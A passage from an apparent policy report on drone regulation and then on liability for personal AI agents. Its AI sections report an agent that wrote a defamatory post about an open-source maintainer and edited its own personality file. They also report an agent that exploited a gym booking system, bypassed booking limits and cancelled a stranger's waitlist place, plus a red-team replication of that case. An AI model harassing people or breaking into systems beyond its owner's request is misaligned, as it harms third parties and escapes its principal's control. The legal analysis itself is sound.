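The roofer's other duties depend on the type of flight. The "open" category covers low-risk flights by drones weighing less than 25 kilograms, which need no permission. The drone must normally stay in the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground, and may not fly over crowds or drop anything. A flight that breaks any of these limits, such as a roof inspection beyond the apprentice's sight, falls into the "specific" category. The roofer must then assess the risks and obtain an authorisation, or declare that the flight follows one of the regulation's standard scenarios. The "certified" category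 covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and requires certificates for both the drone and the operator.

### Who must register and who must take a test

The EU registers operators rather than individual drones, except for drones whose design needs certification. The operator gives a name, address and contact details, and puts the same registration number on every drone that requires one. The table shows the main thresholds for simple flights. The British figures come from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally*.

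| | EU | Britain since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must register | 250 grams or more, or any weight with a camera unless the drone is a toy | 250 grams or more, or 100 grams or more with a camera |
| Pilot must pass an online test | Generally 250 grams or more | 100 grams or more |
| Minimum age for pilots | 16, which countries can lower to 12, with exceptions for toys and supervised flights | None, but children under 12 need supervision |

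The EU also requires registration for a lighter drone that could strike a person with more than 80 joules of energy. A 249-gram drone would have to fly at about 90 kilometres an hour to hit that hard. The camera rule applies to many more drones. Both the European and British versions cover the drone model that hit the firefighting plane over Los Angeles, and American hobbyists can normally fly that model without registering.

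Britain issues an Operator ID, which goes on the drone and identifies whoever is responsible for it, and a separate Flyer ID, which shows that a person has passed the theory test. On January 1, 2026, Britain lowered the drone weight at which a pilot needs a Flyer ID, which had been 250 grams. The change could affect up to 500,000 people, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*.

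Suppose a mother in Bristol gives her 11-year-old son a 249-gram camera drone. He needs a Flyer ID but is too young for an Operator ID, which only adults can hold. His mother must therefore register as the operator, label the drone with her Operator ID, maintain it, and make sure that everyone who flies it, including her son, is competent. She must be with him when he takes the Flyer ID test, and someone aged 16 or over must supervise his flights.

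Once the son turns 12, he can fly alone while his mother is at work. She only has to take the Flyer ID test if she wants to fly the drone herself. When he flies alone, she is an absent owner in all but the strict legal sense, and possibly a non-expert too, but the law requires someone who has studied the rules to be present. She can also check that he has a Flyer ID much more easily than she can judge how well he flies.

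### Flights that nobody can interrupt

A drone that flies itself still has a remote pilot if somebody can take over. The roofer could program her drone to circle a church tower if the apprentice watched it and could intervene. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, calls this automatic flight and allows it in every category.

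The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, while EASA describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. If an apprentice held an override button for a drone with that capability, the drone would meet EASA's description, but the operation would not meet the regulation's definition. The apprentice's duties depend more on the override button than on the drone's intelligence.

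EASA allows autonomous drones in the specific and certified categories, but not in the open category, because its checks on technical compliance are not rigorous enough for them. For an autonomous flight in the specific category, the operator does not have to designate a remote pilot, but must make sure that the pilot's usual tasks are properly allocated throughout the flight. European law therefore does not always require a person who can stop the drone, but the operator must plan for the absence of such a person and usually needs an authority's approval.

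Few operators have gone through that process. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) reports more than two million registered operators at the end of 2024 but only about 3,400 authorisations in the specific category, most of them presumably for flights with a pilot.

Britain uses the same definition. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends keeping it, so that anyone able to change an aircraft's course remains its remote pilot, even if they only watch and almost never act. Some people the Commission consulted wanted a separate "flight supervisor" role for a person overseeing many aircraft. The Commission replied that such a person would be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot and that there was too little experience to define the new role.

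This makes clear who was responsible, but it could be harsh on the person watching. Somebody monitoring twenty drones might be able to stop any of them and still not notice in time that one was about to hit a crane. The Commission accepts that flights with several drones per pilot would need extra safeguards. When nobody can intervene, it would move some of the pilot's responsibilities to the operator, but it found too many unknowns to allocate the rest. The government has until May 2027 to respond in full to the report.

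### Who pays for the damage

Germany treats drone keepers much as it treats car keepers. Under section 33 of its Air Traffic Act, the *Luftverkehrsgesetz*, the keeper of an aircraft is strictly liable if an accident during its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. Drones of any weight count as aircraft under the Act. If the roofer's drone loses power and falls through a windscreen, she must pay even if she maintained it perfectly. The rule is stricter than the one for cars because force majeure is no defence, so even a freak gust of wind would not excuse her.

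The Act caps this liability at 750,000 special drawing rights (an international accounting unit), or roughly €900,000, for aircraft weighing less than 500 kilograms. The limit for deaths and injuries caused by an ordinary car is €5 million. The aircraft cap should easily cover a broken windscreen, but it might not be enough to pay for lifelong care for an injured person.

Germany also requires drone keepers, including hobbyists, to have liability insurance. The EU regulation leaves this choice to other laws and only includes a field in the register for a policy number where insurance is compulsory. Unlike a cyclist hit by a car, the owner of the windscreen normally can't claim directly from the roofer's insurer unless the roofer is insolvent or has disappeared.

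Britain has strict liability too, but places it on the owner. Under *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* (1982), the owner of an aircraft must pay for loss or damage it causes to people or property on land or water, even without proof of negligence. The section does not exempt small drones. It does not apply if the victim's negligence contributed to the loss. If someone else, such as a careless pilot, is also legally liable, the owner can recover the money from that person. When an owner hires out an aircraft without crew for more than 14 days, the liability passes to the hirer.

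The rule fits awkwardly with the Operator ID. If the boy in Bristol breaks a neighbour's conservatory roof, the number on the drone identifies his mother. But she gave him the drone, so he probably owns it, and section 76 makes the owner liable. Read literally, the section lets the neighbour claim from an 11-year-old with no money without proving fault. To claim from the mother, the neighbour might have to prove that she was careless, perhaps by letting him fly unsupervised. A court could avoid this result, for instance by deciding that she had kept ownership of the drone. The German test suits families better because it depends on who has the drone at their disposal and pays for it.

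British law does not require insurance for drones under 20 kilograms flown for fun, although commercial operators must have it. A hobbyist can therefore be strictly liable but unable to pay. Section 76 also excludes damage to aircraft in the air, so it would not have covered a collision like the one over Los Angeles.

### Does a short test make pilots competent?

The European and British tests each have 40 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 75%. The EU test covers subjects such as airspace restrictions, privacy and the limits of human performance. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Prepare for the Flyer ID theory test*, the British test is free, and candidates can consult the official drone code during the test and try as often as they like. They must pass it again every five years.

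Someone who knows too little can pass such a test by guessing. If every question had four options, a candidate who knew 24 answers and guessed the other 16 would reach the pass mark of 30 about one time in five. Within four attempts, that candidate would more likely than not pass, even without consulting the drone code. A high pass rate would therefore be weak evidence of what pilots know.

The test also involves no flying. In the EU, pilots who want to fly certain heavier drones closer to bystanders must complete practical training and pass a second theory exam. But they train by themselves and declare that they have done it, so unlike learner drivers, they don't have to show an examiner that they can control the drone.

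However, steering may not be the main problem. Modern consumer drones hover by themselves, and many of the dangerous flights described in the previous section involved people flying too high or in the wrong place. The test can usefully teach a pilot that European rules prohibit flying near an emergency response without permission, but he may still fly near a fire out of curiosity.

Comparing incidents before and after people had to take the test would give better evidence. Britain's change in January 2026 offers a good opportunity because it extended the requirement to many people who fly light drones. In June, DroneXL (2026) asserted that British skies had not become measurably safer, but it gave no figures and had less than six months to judge by.

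A more basic problem with European incident data has been unclear reporting rules. A 2020 Commission evaluation found that the rules needed to be clearer about which drone incidents people had to report, according to recitals reproduced by Europalov. The EU published an amended list of reportable incidents in July 2026, which should make later years easier to compare. For now, the case for the test is mostly that it takes a hobbyist only half an hour, which is reasonable for knowing the main rules. But passing it is weak evidence that someone can handle an emergency.

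### Gatwick

On the evening of December 19, 2018, a security officer at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported seeing drones. Further sightings kept the runway closed for most of the next 33 hours. The closure disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers, and the airline easyJet put its losses at £15 million.

Sussex Police arrested a local couple and released them without charge. The couple had been at work during the sightings and did not own a drone, and the police later paid about £200,000 in compensation and legal costs. The force closed its investigation in September 2019 without identifying a culprit. It had collected 129 reports of sightings, 109 of them from witnesses it considered credible, such as pilots and airport staff. But nobody produced a confirmed photograph of a drone, and some people doubt that there was one.

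Britain did not require drone operators to register until November 2019. An earlier register would probably not have solved the case. The police never recovered a drone, so they had no number to look up, and a person planning to close an airport was unlikely to put their own number on it. The test would not have helped either, since flying beside the runway was already illegal and whoever did it presumably knew that.

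Remote ID might have helped the police rule out innocent pilots nearby, but they would still have had to find the other drone by radar, by camera or by chance. Strict liability and compulsory insurance cannot help a victim until somebody identifies the owner. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau can compensate people injured by untraceable drivers, but there is no obvious equivalent for drones.

### The EU's plans for lighter drones

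In late 2025, drone sightings closed airports in Munich, Copenhagen, Oslo and Belgium. The Commission's action plan followed in February 2026. It proposes to extend registration and Remote ID to all drones above 100 grams, and to prevent a drone from taking off until someone has entered an operator's registration number. The Commission says the growing number of unregistered drones increases the risk of misuse. It planned to propose the legal changes by the end of September.

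EASA has since drafted more detailed rules. DroneXL reports that the draft would also require people flying camera drones between 100 and 250 grams to complete an online theory course. Most camera drone operators already have to register, although DroneXL describes the proposal as bringing nearly every camera drone into registration. For operators who already have to register, the larger changes would be the course, Remote ID and the block on take-off.

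DroneXL objects that hostile pilots will never register, so the rules would mainly produce a database of law-abiding hobbyists. It adds that many of the drone sightings reported in 2025 were planes and stars. The Commission, like the American officials who defended Remote ID, expects the rules to help authorities concentrate on the drones that don't comply. The action plan also proposes better equipment for detecting drones that broadcast nothing.

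The block on take-off is easier to justify as a way to reach owners who don't know the rules than as a defence against hostile pilots. A parent who has never heard of registration would find out before the first flight, when the drone would not start. Someone who can alter the software or build a drone from parts could still avoid the block, and a thief could fly a drone that already contained its owner's number. DroneXL expects the first changes to apply from mid-2028 at the earliest and the full set not before 2031. EASA has also proposed a lighter form of drone traffic management, which would let countries start with fewer compulsory services where drone traffic is sparse.

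## Two incidents caused by personal AI agents

In early 2026, anyone could install an OpenClaw agent and let it act online without registering it, because OpenClaw had no equivalent of the take-off block planned for European drones. Two of these agents reportedly harmed strangers in the first four months of the year. One victim never learned the owner's name, and the other may still not know that an agent was involved.

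### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, free software for drawing charts, and reviews code that outsiders submit. In February 2026 an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, submitted a change meant to make matplotlib slightly faster. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed crustacean emoji on the account's profile, which hinted at OpenClaw. Shambaugh declined the change.

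Shambaugh explains why in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts about the episode. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, because reviewing them takes up volunteers' time. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the type of computer to be worth making, so they would have rejected it from a person too.

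The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog attacking Shambaugh, and linked to it in the public discussion of the code. It complained that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

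The damage to Shambaugh's reputation is hard to measure. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He spent hours that day writing a reply, which he believes limited the harm. He acknowledges that he was also unusually well prepared. He already knew how OpenClaw worked, recognised that the author was an agent, and had removed his personal details from data brokers' databases. Someone without that knowledge might have feared that an obsessive stranger was after them.

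Shambaugh was harmed a second time when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Nobody had yet come forward to answer for the agent, but Shambaugh thinks accountability worked properly in the case of the article, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect.

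### The owner's account

Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and somebody did six days after the attack. The owner called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

The owner had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the results. The agent was also told to schedule its own reminders and write a blog, so that the owner could read about its work without receiving messages. In the statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, the owner described sending replies of five to ten words and supervising the agent very little. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The owner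 denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent passed on complaints about it, the owner told it to act more professionally and left it running.

OpenClaw agents also read a soul document, a file that describes their personality. The version the owner released called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to hold its ground when it was right, champion free speech and work problems out before asking for help. It prohibited leaking private information and being an "asshole", called everything else "fair game", and contained no instruction to attack anyone.

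The agent could edit this file itself, and the owner did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added or changed. An owner may therefore approve harmless instructions and, a few weeks later, be running an agent with different ones.

The owner seems to have been technically competent. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data from it. They also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These measures did not protect strangers from the agent, and they made the owner harder to trace.

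### What remains uncertain

Nobody has independently confirmed the owner's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the owner's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He is well informed, but he based these estimates only on the agent's public activity and the owner's word.

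The activity record is the best evidence that software did the work. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The attack appeared eight hours after this activity began. The agent also produced long posts, with obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have researched and written them. The owner's statement, by contrast, had spelling mistakes and a different style.

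But an agent that works through the night can still receive a message from its owner at any point. The owner had a reason to play down their involvement, and could have invented the soul document. Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which gave them a way to profit from the publicity. Shambaugh thinks that person was probably an unconnected opportunist.

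The agent's explanations were of little use. In one comment it wrote that its owner had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. A full log of the owner's messages and the agent's actions could settle most of these questions, but the anonymous owner was the person best placed to supply one.

Shambaugh argues that whether someone ordered the attack matters less than people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is true of the danger to future victims, but what this owner deserves depends a good deal on whether they ordered the attack or carelessly let it happen.

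### Finding and stopping MJ Rathbun

Shambaugh could not identify the owner when the attack appeared. The companies that supplied the models and hosted the accounts may have held useful records, but each would have had only part of the information. He later found clues to the owner's location and background, but chose not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

GitHub could presumably have suspended the account, and the model companies could have cut off a customer they recognised. The agent still kept submitting code and blogging for days. After the owner came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record, since deleting it would have destroyed evidence. The account then went quiet.

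The owner apologised, though Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted. He does not mention receiving any money. The owner also stayed anonymous, and so avoided the kind of damage to their reputation that the agent had tried to do to Shambaugh's.

### The fitness class in Melbourne

The other incident happened in April 2026 but became widely known only in August, when ABC News Australia reported it. Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, had been using OpenClaw to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, he gave it instructions through WhatsApp, and it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

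Bird asked the agent to book him into popular classes at his gym. It found a weakness in the booking software, reserved places much further ahead than the rules allowed, and told him so. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him up. The agent replied that it had tried cancelling the place of the person at the front and succeeded, so Bird was now third.

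Bird had not asked the agent to remove anyone, according to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*. He asked to be moved up, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), or asked whether this was possible, according to other reports. In either case, the agent tested an unauthorised action on a real customer. But Bird already knew that it had got round the booking limit, and stopping it then would have prevented the cancellation.

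Bird told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent explained the failure with technical details about the booking system. The displaced customer would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. Bird then had the agent draft a warning to the software company about the weakness, and he approved it before it went out.

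Bird learned of the problem from the agent. None of the reports suggests that the gym or the displaced customer had noticed it. The gym could presumably have identified Bird from his bookings if it had investigated, but the customer would have needed the gym's help to do so. Bird could stop the agent at any time, and Anthropic could have cut off his access to Claude, but neither step would have given the customer back the lost place.

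The customer lost first place on a waiting list and may have missed a class as a result. The reports don't mention any compensation or apology, or a phone call to the gym, which might have put the customer back in first place. Bird told ABC that he "didn't beat [himself] up about it", but he took it as a warning to use the agent responsibly.

### Did it happen as Bird described?

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Bird and the messages he shared. The reports do not name the gym or the software company. The company told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to ABC. Bird has deleted the blog post he wrote at the time and declined a BBC interview. Some readers suspected him of seeking publicity because he is head of AI at Affinda, which sells AI products.

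The security company Aikido tested whether the story was plausible by building an imitation booking site with similar weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6, running through OpenClaw, bypassed the booking limit in nine of ten runs, according to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026). In two runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking. The test makes Bird's account much more believable, but it can't confirm what happened at a real gym. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to behave this way. The test doesn't contradict him, because it covered only one model and newer ones had come out by August.

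The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, responded the day after ABC's report by advising people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a human review and approve their actions, especially where other people might be affected (ASD, 2026). Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk, so limiting agents to low-risk tasks would not have prevented the incident. Requiring approval might have, if the user had been asked to approve cancelling another customer's place and not just updating the waiting list.

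The software company could have prevented the harm itself by letting customers cancel only their own places. Niusha Shafiabady, a computing professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that fragile systems like this were the real risk. Better security would protect customers from dishonest people as well as from agents. But it would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun needed only a blog and a GitHub account to attack him.

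### How representative are these cases?

The two incidents show that an agent can harm a stranger while carrying out an ordinary task, and that its owner may find out only afterwards. They are weaker evidence about non-expert owners, because both owners had technical skills. MJ Rathbun's owner could set up an isolated machine and switch between models. Bird works in AI and understood the problem well enough to have the weakness reported. A less technical owner in Bird's position might have been pleased to move up the queue and asked no further questions.

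Both agents were also self-hosted, and both incidents happened before Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and Dots in September. Neither incident shows how quickly those companies would identify an owner, stop an agent or help a victim.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that another OpenClaw owner, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave his agent access to his text messages. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. In a case resembling Shambaugh's, an agent called Tom published complaints about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. These cases make it less likely that the MJ Rathbun incident was an isolated case, but journalists pick such stories because they are strange, so they don't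 show how common such incidents are.

### Counting the harm

The AI Incident Database, one of the public databases that collect reports of AI incidents, accepts submissions from anyone. Its entry on the gym case, *Andrew Bird*, is number 1642 and groups two reports. The entry lists Bird as the deployer, and Anthropic and Steinberger as developers. The database numbers incidents involving all kinds of AI together, so the entry's number doesn't show how many involved personal agents. The database also holds Shambaugh's account of the MJ Rathbun case.

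A researcher could search these entries for personal agents, but would still have to decide which harms to count. Yao recounts that Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos that he could not afford, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. That loss fell mainly on the owner, whereas Boyd's agent bothered both its owner and other people. A count meant to guide liability rules would need to separate harm to owners from harm to others and record how serious each harm was.

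Descriptions of the same incident also vary. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in another incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. Its title could suggest that the customer lost a confirmed place in the class. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the agent bumped someone from the class, whereas most accounts say it removed them from the waiting list. The difference is small here, but similar errors across hundreds of entries could distort estimates of how much harm agents cause.

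The largest gap is probably unreported incidents. Shambaugh's case became known because the victim wrote about it, and the gym case because the agent's owner did. Someone who drops a place on a waiting list has little reason to suspect an AI agent. Suppose that each week one in every million Muse users had an agent that harmed a stranger. With 3 million weekly users, that would be about 150 incidents a year, of which newspapers might report two.

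To estimate the actual rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents carry out and how many of those tasks cause harm. Providers of hosted agents could supply the number of tasks and check a random sample for harm to other people. For self-hosted agents, surveys of businesses such as gyms and review sites might find some of the missing cases, if those businesses can tell an agent from a customer.

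## Who is liable for a personal AI agent under present law

If the building firm finds out whose agent accused it overnight of taking deposits and disappearing, it could sue the woman who owns the agent or the company that supplied the agent, but neither claim is certain to succeed. Personal agents are so new that lawyers have to reason mostly from older rules about people and products. Under those rules, the woman's absence and lack of expertise often help her.

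### Was the owner careless?

In a negligence claim, the firm must point to something a careful owner would have done differently. It could criticise how she chose or instructed the agent, or her failure to watch it.

She can defend her choice fairly easily if she picked a hosted agent that a large company advertises to people without technical experience. If she installed OpenClaw, the firm could argue that a novice should not run software that, according to its documentation, relies on the operator to contain the damage after a break-in. In that case her lack of expertise counts against her, because taking on a job that one can't do competently can be careless.

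Her instructions are easier to criticise. She gave the agent access to her reviews account and told it not to wake her, so nobody would check an accusation before the firm's customers read it. The firm could cite the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to have a human approve an agent's actions. She would reply that she asked the agent to get her deposit back, not to post a public warning.

The owner's failure to watch the agent is the firm's weakest argument. The firm has to show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm, but the owner, as a non-expert, could not have found the mistake in the agent's log. An expert owner could not use this defence.

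She could also argue that she could not have foreseen this particular mistake. Courts normally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, in which workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy was burned in an unexpected explosion. The workers' employer was still liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. The paper argues that deployers ought to know from published incidents that disobedient agents can cause harm. It is mainly about organisations, and a court might expect less of a private individual, at least until such incidents become common knowledge.

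She has few excuses left once she learns what happened. If she reads the posts and leaves them up, the firm can blame her for that decision. MJ Rathbun's owner would have trouble on this point, having left the agent running after hearing complaints about it.

Because lost income is hard to recover in negligence, the firm would probably sue for defamation instead. In the United States, a private claimant generally must show that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true, which raises the same questions about how careful she was. English law does not require proof of carelessness, but a company must show serious financial loss. The woman could also argue that she did not knowingly take part in publishing words she had never seen.

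### Is the agent like an employee?

The firm could try to avoid the question of whether she was careless by comparing the AI agent to an employee. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, requires both to consent to this relationship. Software can't legally consent, so a court would have to extend the rules by analogy.

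The analogy could reward the owner for being absent. A principal's liability often depends on their control over the agent's work. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes another scholar, Oliver, who warned that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate." An owner who approved every email would look like an employer, while the woman who went to bed would look like a customer who had hired a contractor. The more careful owner would then be more likely to be held liable. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless car cannot reduce their keeper liability by supervising the car less, because that liability does not depend on control.

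Other parts of agency law limit this escape from liability. Under the Restatement, principals are liable for wrongs they authorised or ratified (roughly, accepted after learning of them), and for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising the agent. But liability for negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Kolt would assign liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, so the provider would usually pay rather than the woman.

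Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, draw a different conclusion from the same law. They would attribute the agent's conduct to an identifiable human principal without making the software a legal person. They argue that courts have long inferred or imputed intent for practical purposes, and that the law already has rules for contracts made by electronic agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

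If courts applied the same thinking to the posts, the woman could not escape liability by saying she was asleep at the time. But the building firm never had any dealings with her, unlike a business that chooses to accept an order from a program. A court would also have to decide whose conduct the posts were, because the woman assigned the task but the provider supplied the software that confused the two firms.

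### What did the owner ask for?

Yao tries to divide responsibility by examining the harmful step in the agent's log, and distinguishes three types of interaction:

- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary rules on defective products apply.
- **Collaboration.** Usually the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares this agent to an independent contractor, whose customer is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The category also covers people who follow an AI's advice, such as lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.
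- **Autonomous drift.** The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own and the employer stops being liable.

The woman wanted her deposit back. Posting a bad review could help her get it, since it might embarrass the builder into paying. Writing to people who had asked about the firm is harder to explain this way and looks more like drift. In either case, Yao would expect the agent to get confirmation before taking a step that was legally risky or affected other people. A developer that had not built in such a check could bear much of the liability.

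Her instruction not to be woken might increase her share of the blame if the product had come with a clear explanation of the risk. But Yao does not think general permission to send messages covers false accusations.

This approach suits non-expert owners because it bases liability on what the software gave them a chance to approve, not on what errors they could have found. But someone harmed by a human contractor can sue the contractor, whereas someone harmed by an AI agent needs a developer who can pay, and volunteers may have written the software for a self-hosted agent. Yao accepts that compulsory insurance, strict liability or compensation funds work better when the liable party cannot pay damages, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

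A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, proposes a simpler scale with five levels of autonomy. Liability would stay largely with users at the lower levels and move to developers at the higher ones. The brief cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a model, but that Act supports only part of the proposal, because British victims still claim first from the user's insurer.

### Suing the provider

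The provider probably has much more money than the woman and is better able to fix the software. To win a product liability claim against it in the United States, the firm would first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed in a case about a teenager's death. A second obstacle is that product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses.

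A neighbour with property damage would have a better chance. Suppose the woman's agent switches off her boiler to cut her heating bill while she is away in January, and a pipe bursts and floods the flat below. The neighbour could argue that a safer agent would have asked the woman first.

Yao proposes a standard of care that would require such a check before actions that are irreversible or affect third parties. Providers would also have to show users how uncertain the agent's advice is, check periodically that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A court could tell whether a product had these features without understanding how the model works.

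The confirmation check might not have saved the flat, though, because an owner who doesn't think about frozen pipes could approve switching off the boiler. Yao also warns that people may get used to approving whatever appears on the screen.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that ordinary tort law can deal with AI agents if courts and legislators make some targeted changes. The difficulty of proving what caused a loss, for example, resembles the difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Herbosch would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the neighbour because claimants who prove a manufacturing defect don't have to show that a better design was feasible. But she would still need evidence about the training data, and the provider may be the only one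 who has it.

An essay in Lawfare argues that users should remain accountable so that developers don't bear the whole burden of misuse. Its example is a doctor who treats a patient solely on the basis of GPT-5's analysis. This is a good reason to hold doctors responsible, but a weaker reason to hold users responsible when they have no relevant expertise.

Stricter duties for developers could also have side effects. Kolt suggests that if courts expected more from an agent built for a particular field than from a general one, well-resourced companies might stop building specialised agents, and smaller companies might then supply less reliable ones.

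A pending case may clarify how much care AI companies must take. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. A ruling might still not settle who is liable for an agent that a customer runs.

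### When nobody intended a crime

An agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. Suppose an American owner's agent breaks into a gym's booking system and cancels a stranger's place, much as Andrew Bird's agent reportedly did in Melbourne. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that intent is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself.

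The owner may have wanted only a place in the class, and the software has no intent that a court would recognise. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that nobody might be liable in such cases under present law, according to Stanciuc.

The warning is most convincing when applied to owners who knew nothing. An owner who learns that the agent has bypassed one booking limit and then asks it for another favour is in a weaker position. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if someone believed that a crime was probably taking place and took steps to avoid confirming it. An owner who tells an agent not to wake them because they want to sleep would not normally meet that test.

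The displaced customer could try to sue, but private claims under the hacking law usually require at least $5,000 in losses, far more than a place in a fitness class is worth.

Gervais and Nay would use a set of factors to decide when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. This seems more acceptable for damages, which an insurer might be able to cover, than for prison, because imprisoning an owner for an intention that no person had would be much harsher.

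### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code.

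Courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to machines that behave unpredictably, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). In an example from another California Legislature analysis, an AI generates defamatory content and the defendant blames the system's independence.

The law covers the woman because she used an AI. If the firm sued her in California, she could not defend herself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously. But AB 316 leaves her every other defence. She could still present evidence that:

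- her conduct did not cause the harm, because watching the agent would have made no difference
- she could not have foreseen the harm
- somebody else, such as the provider, was partly or wholly at fault.

These are the arguments a non-expert owner most needs. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own but can argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. This distinction may also be hard to apply in practice, because much of the same evidence would support both arguments.

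AB 316 does not give victims a new claim, so the firm would still have to prove defamation or negligence. The law may help most when the owner and the provider would otherwise both blame the software. They now have to blame each other, which gives each a reason to produce evidence against the other.

### The European Union

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026, only natural persons can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or loss of data, but not for property they use only for work or data used for professional purposes.

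The neighbour with the flooded flat could therefore claim from the provider if the agent was defective. The building firm could not, because it is a company and its losses are to income and reputation. Shambaugh could not claim for reputational damage either.

Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could give the neighbour access to a hosted agent's logs. If the manufacturer fails to comply, courts must presume that the product was defective. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it is defective. In many countries, the provider could still escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

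The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects many volunteers who contribute to OpenClaw, but it also leaves victims fewer people to claim from. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for the software's defects.

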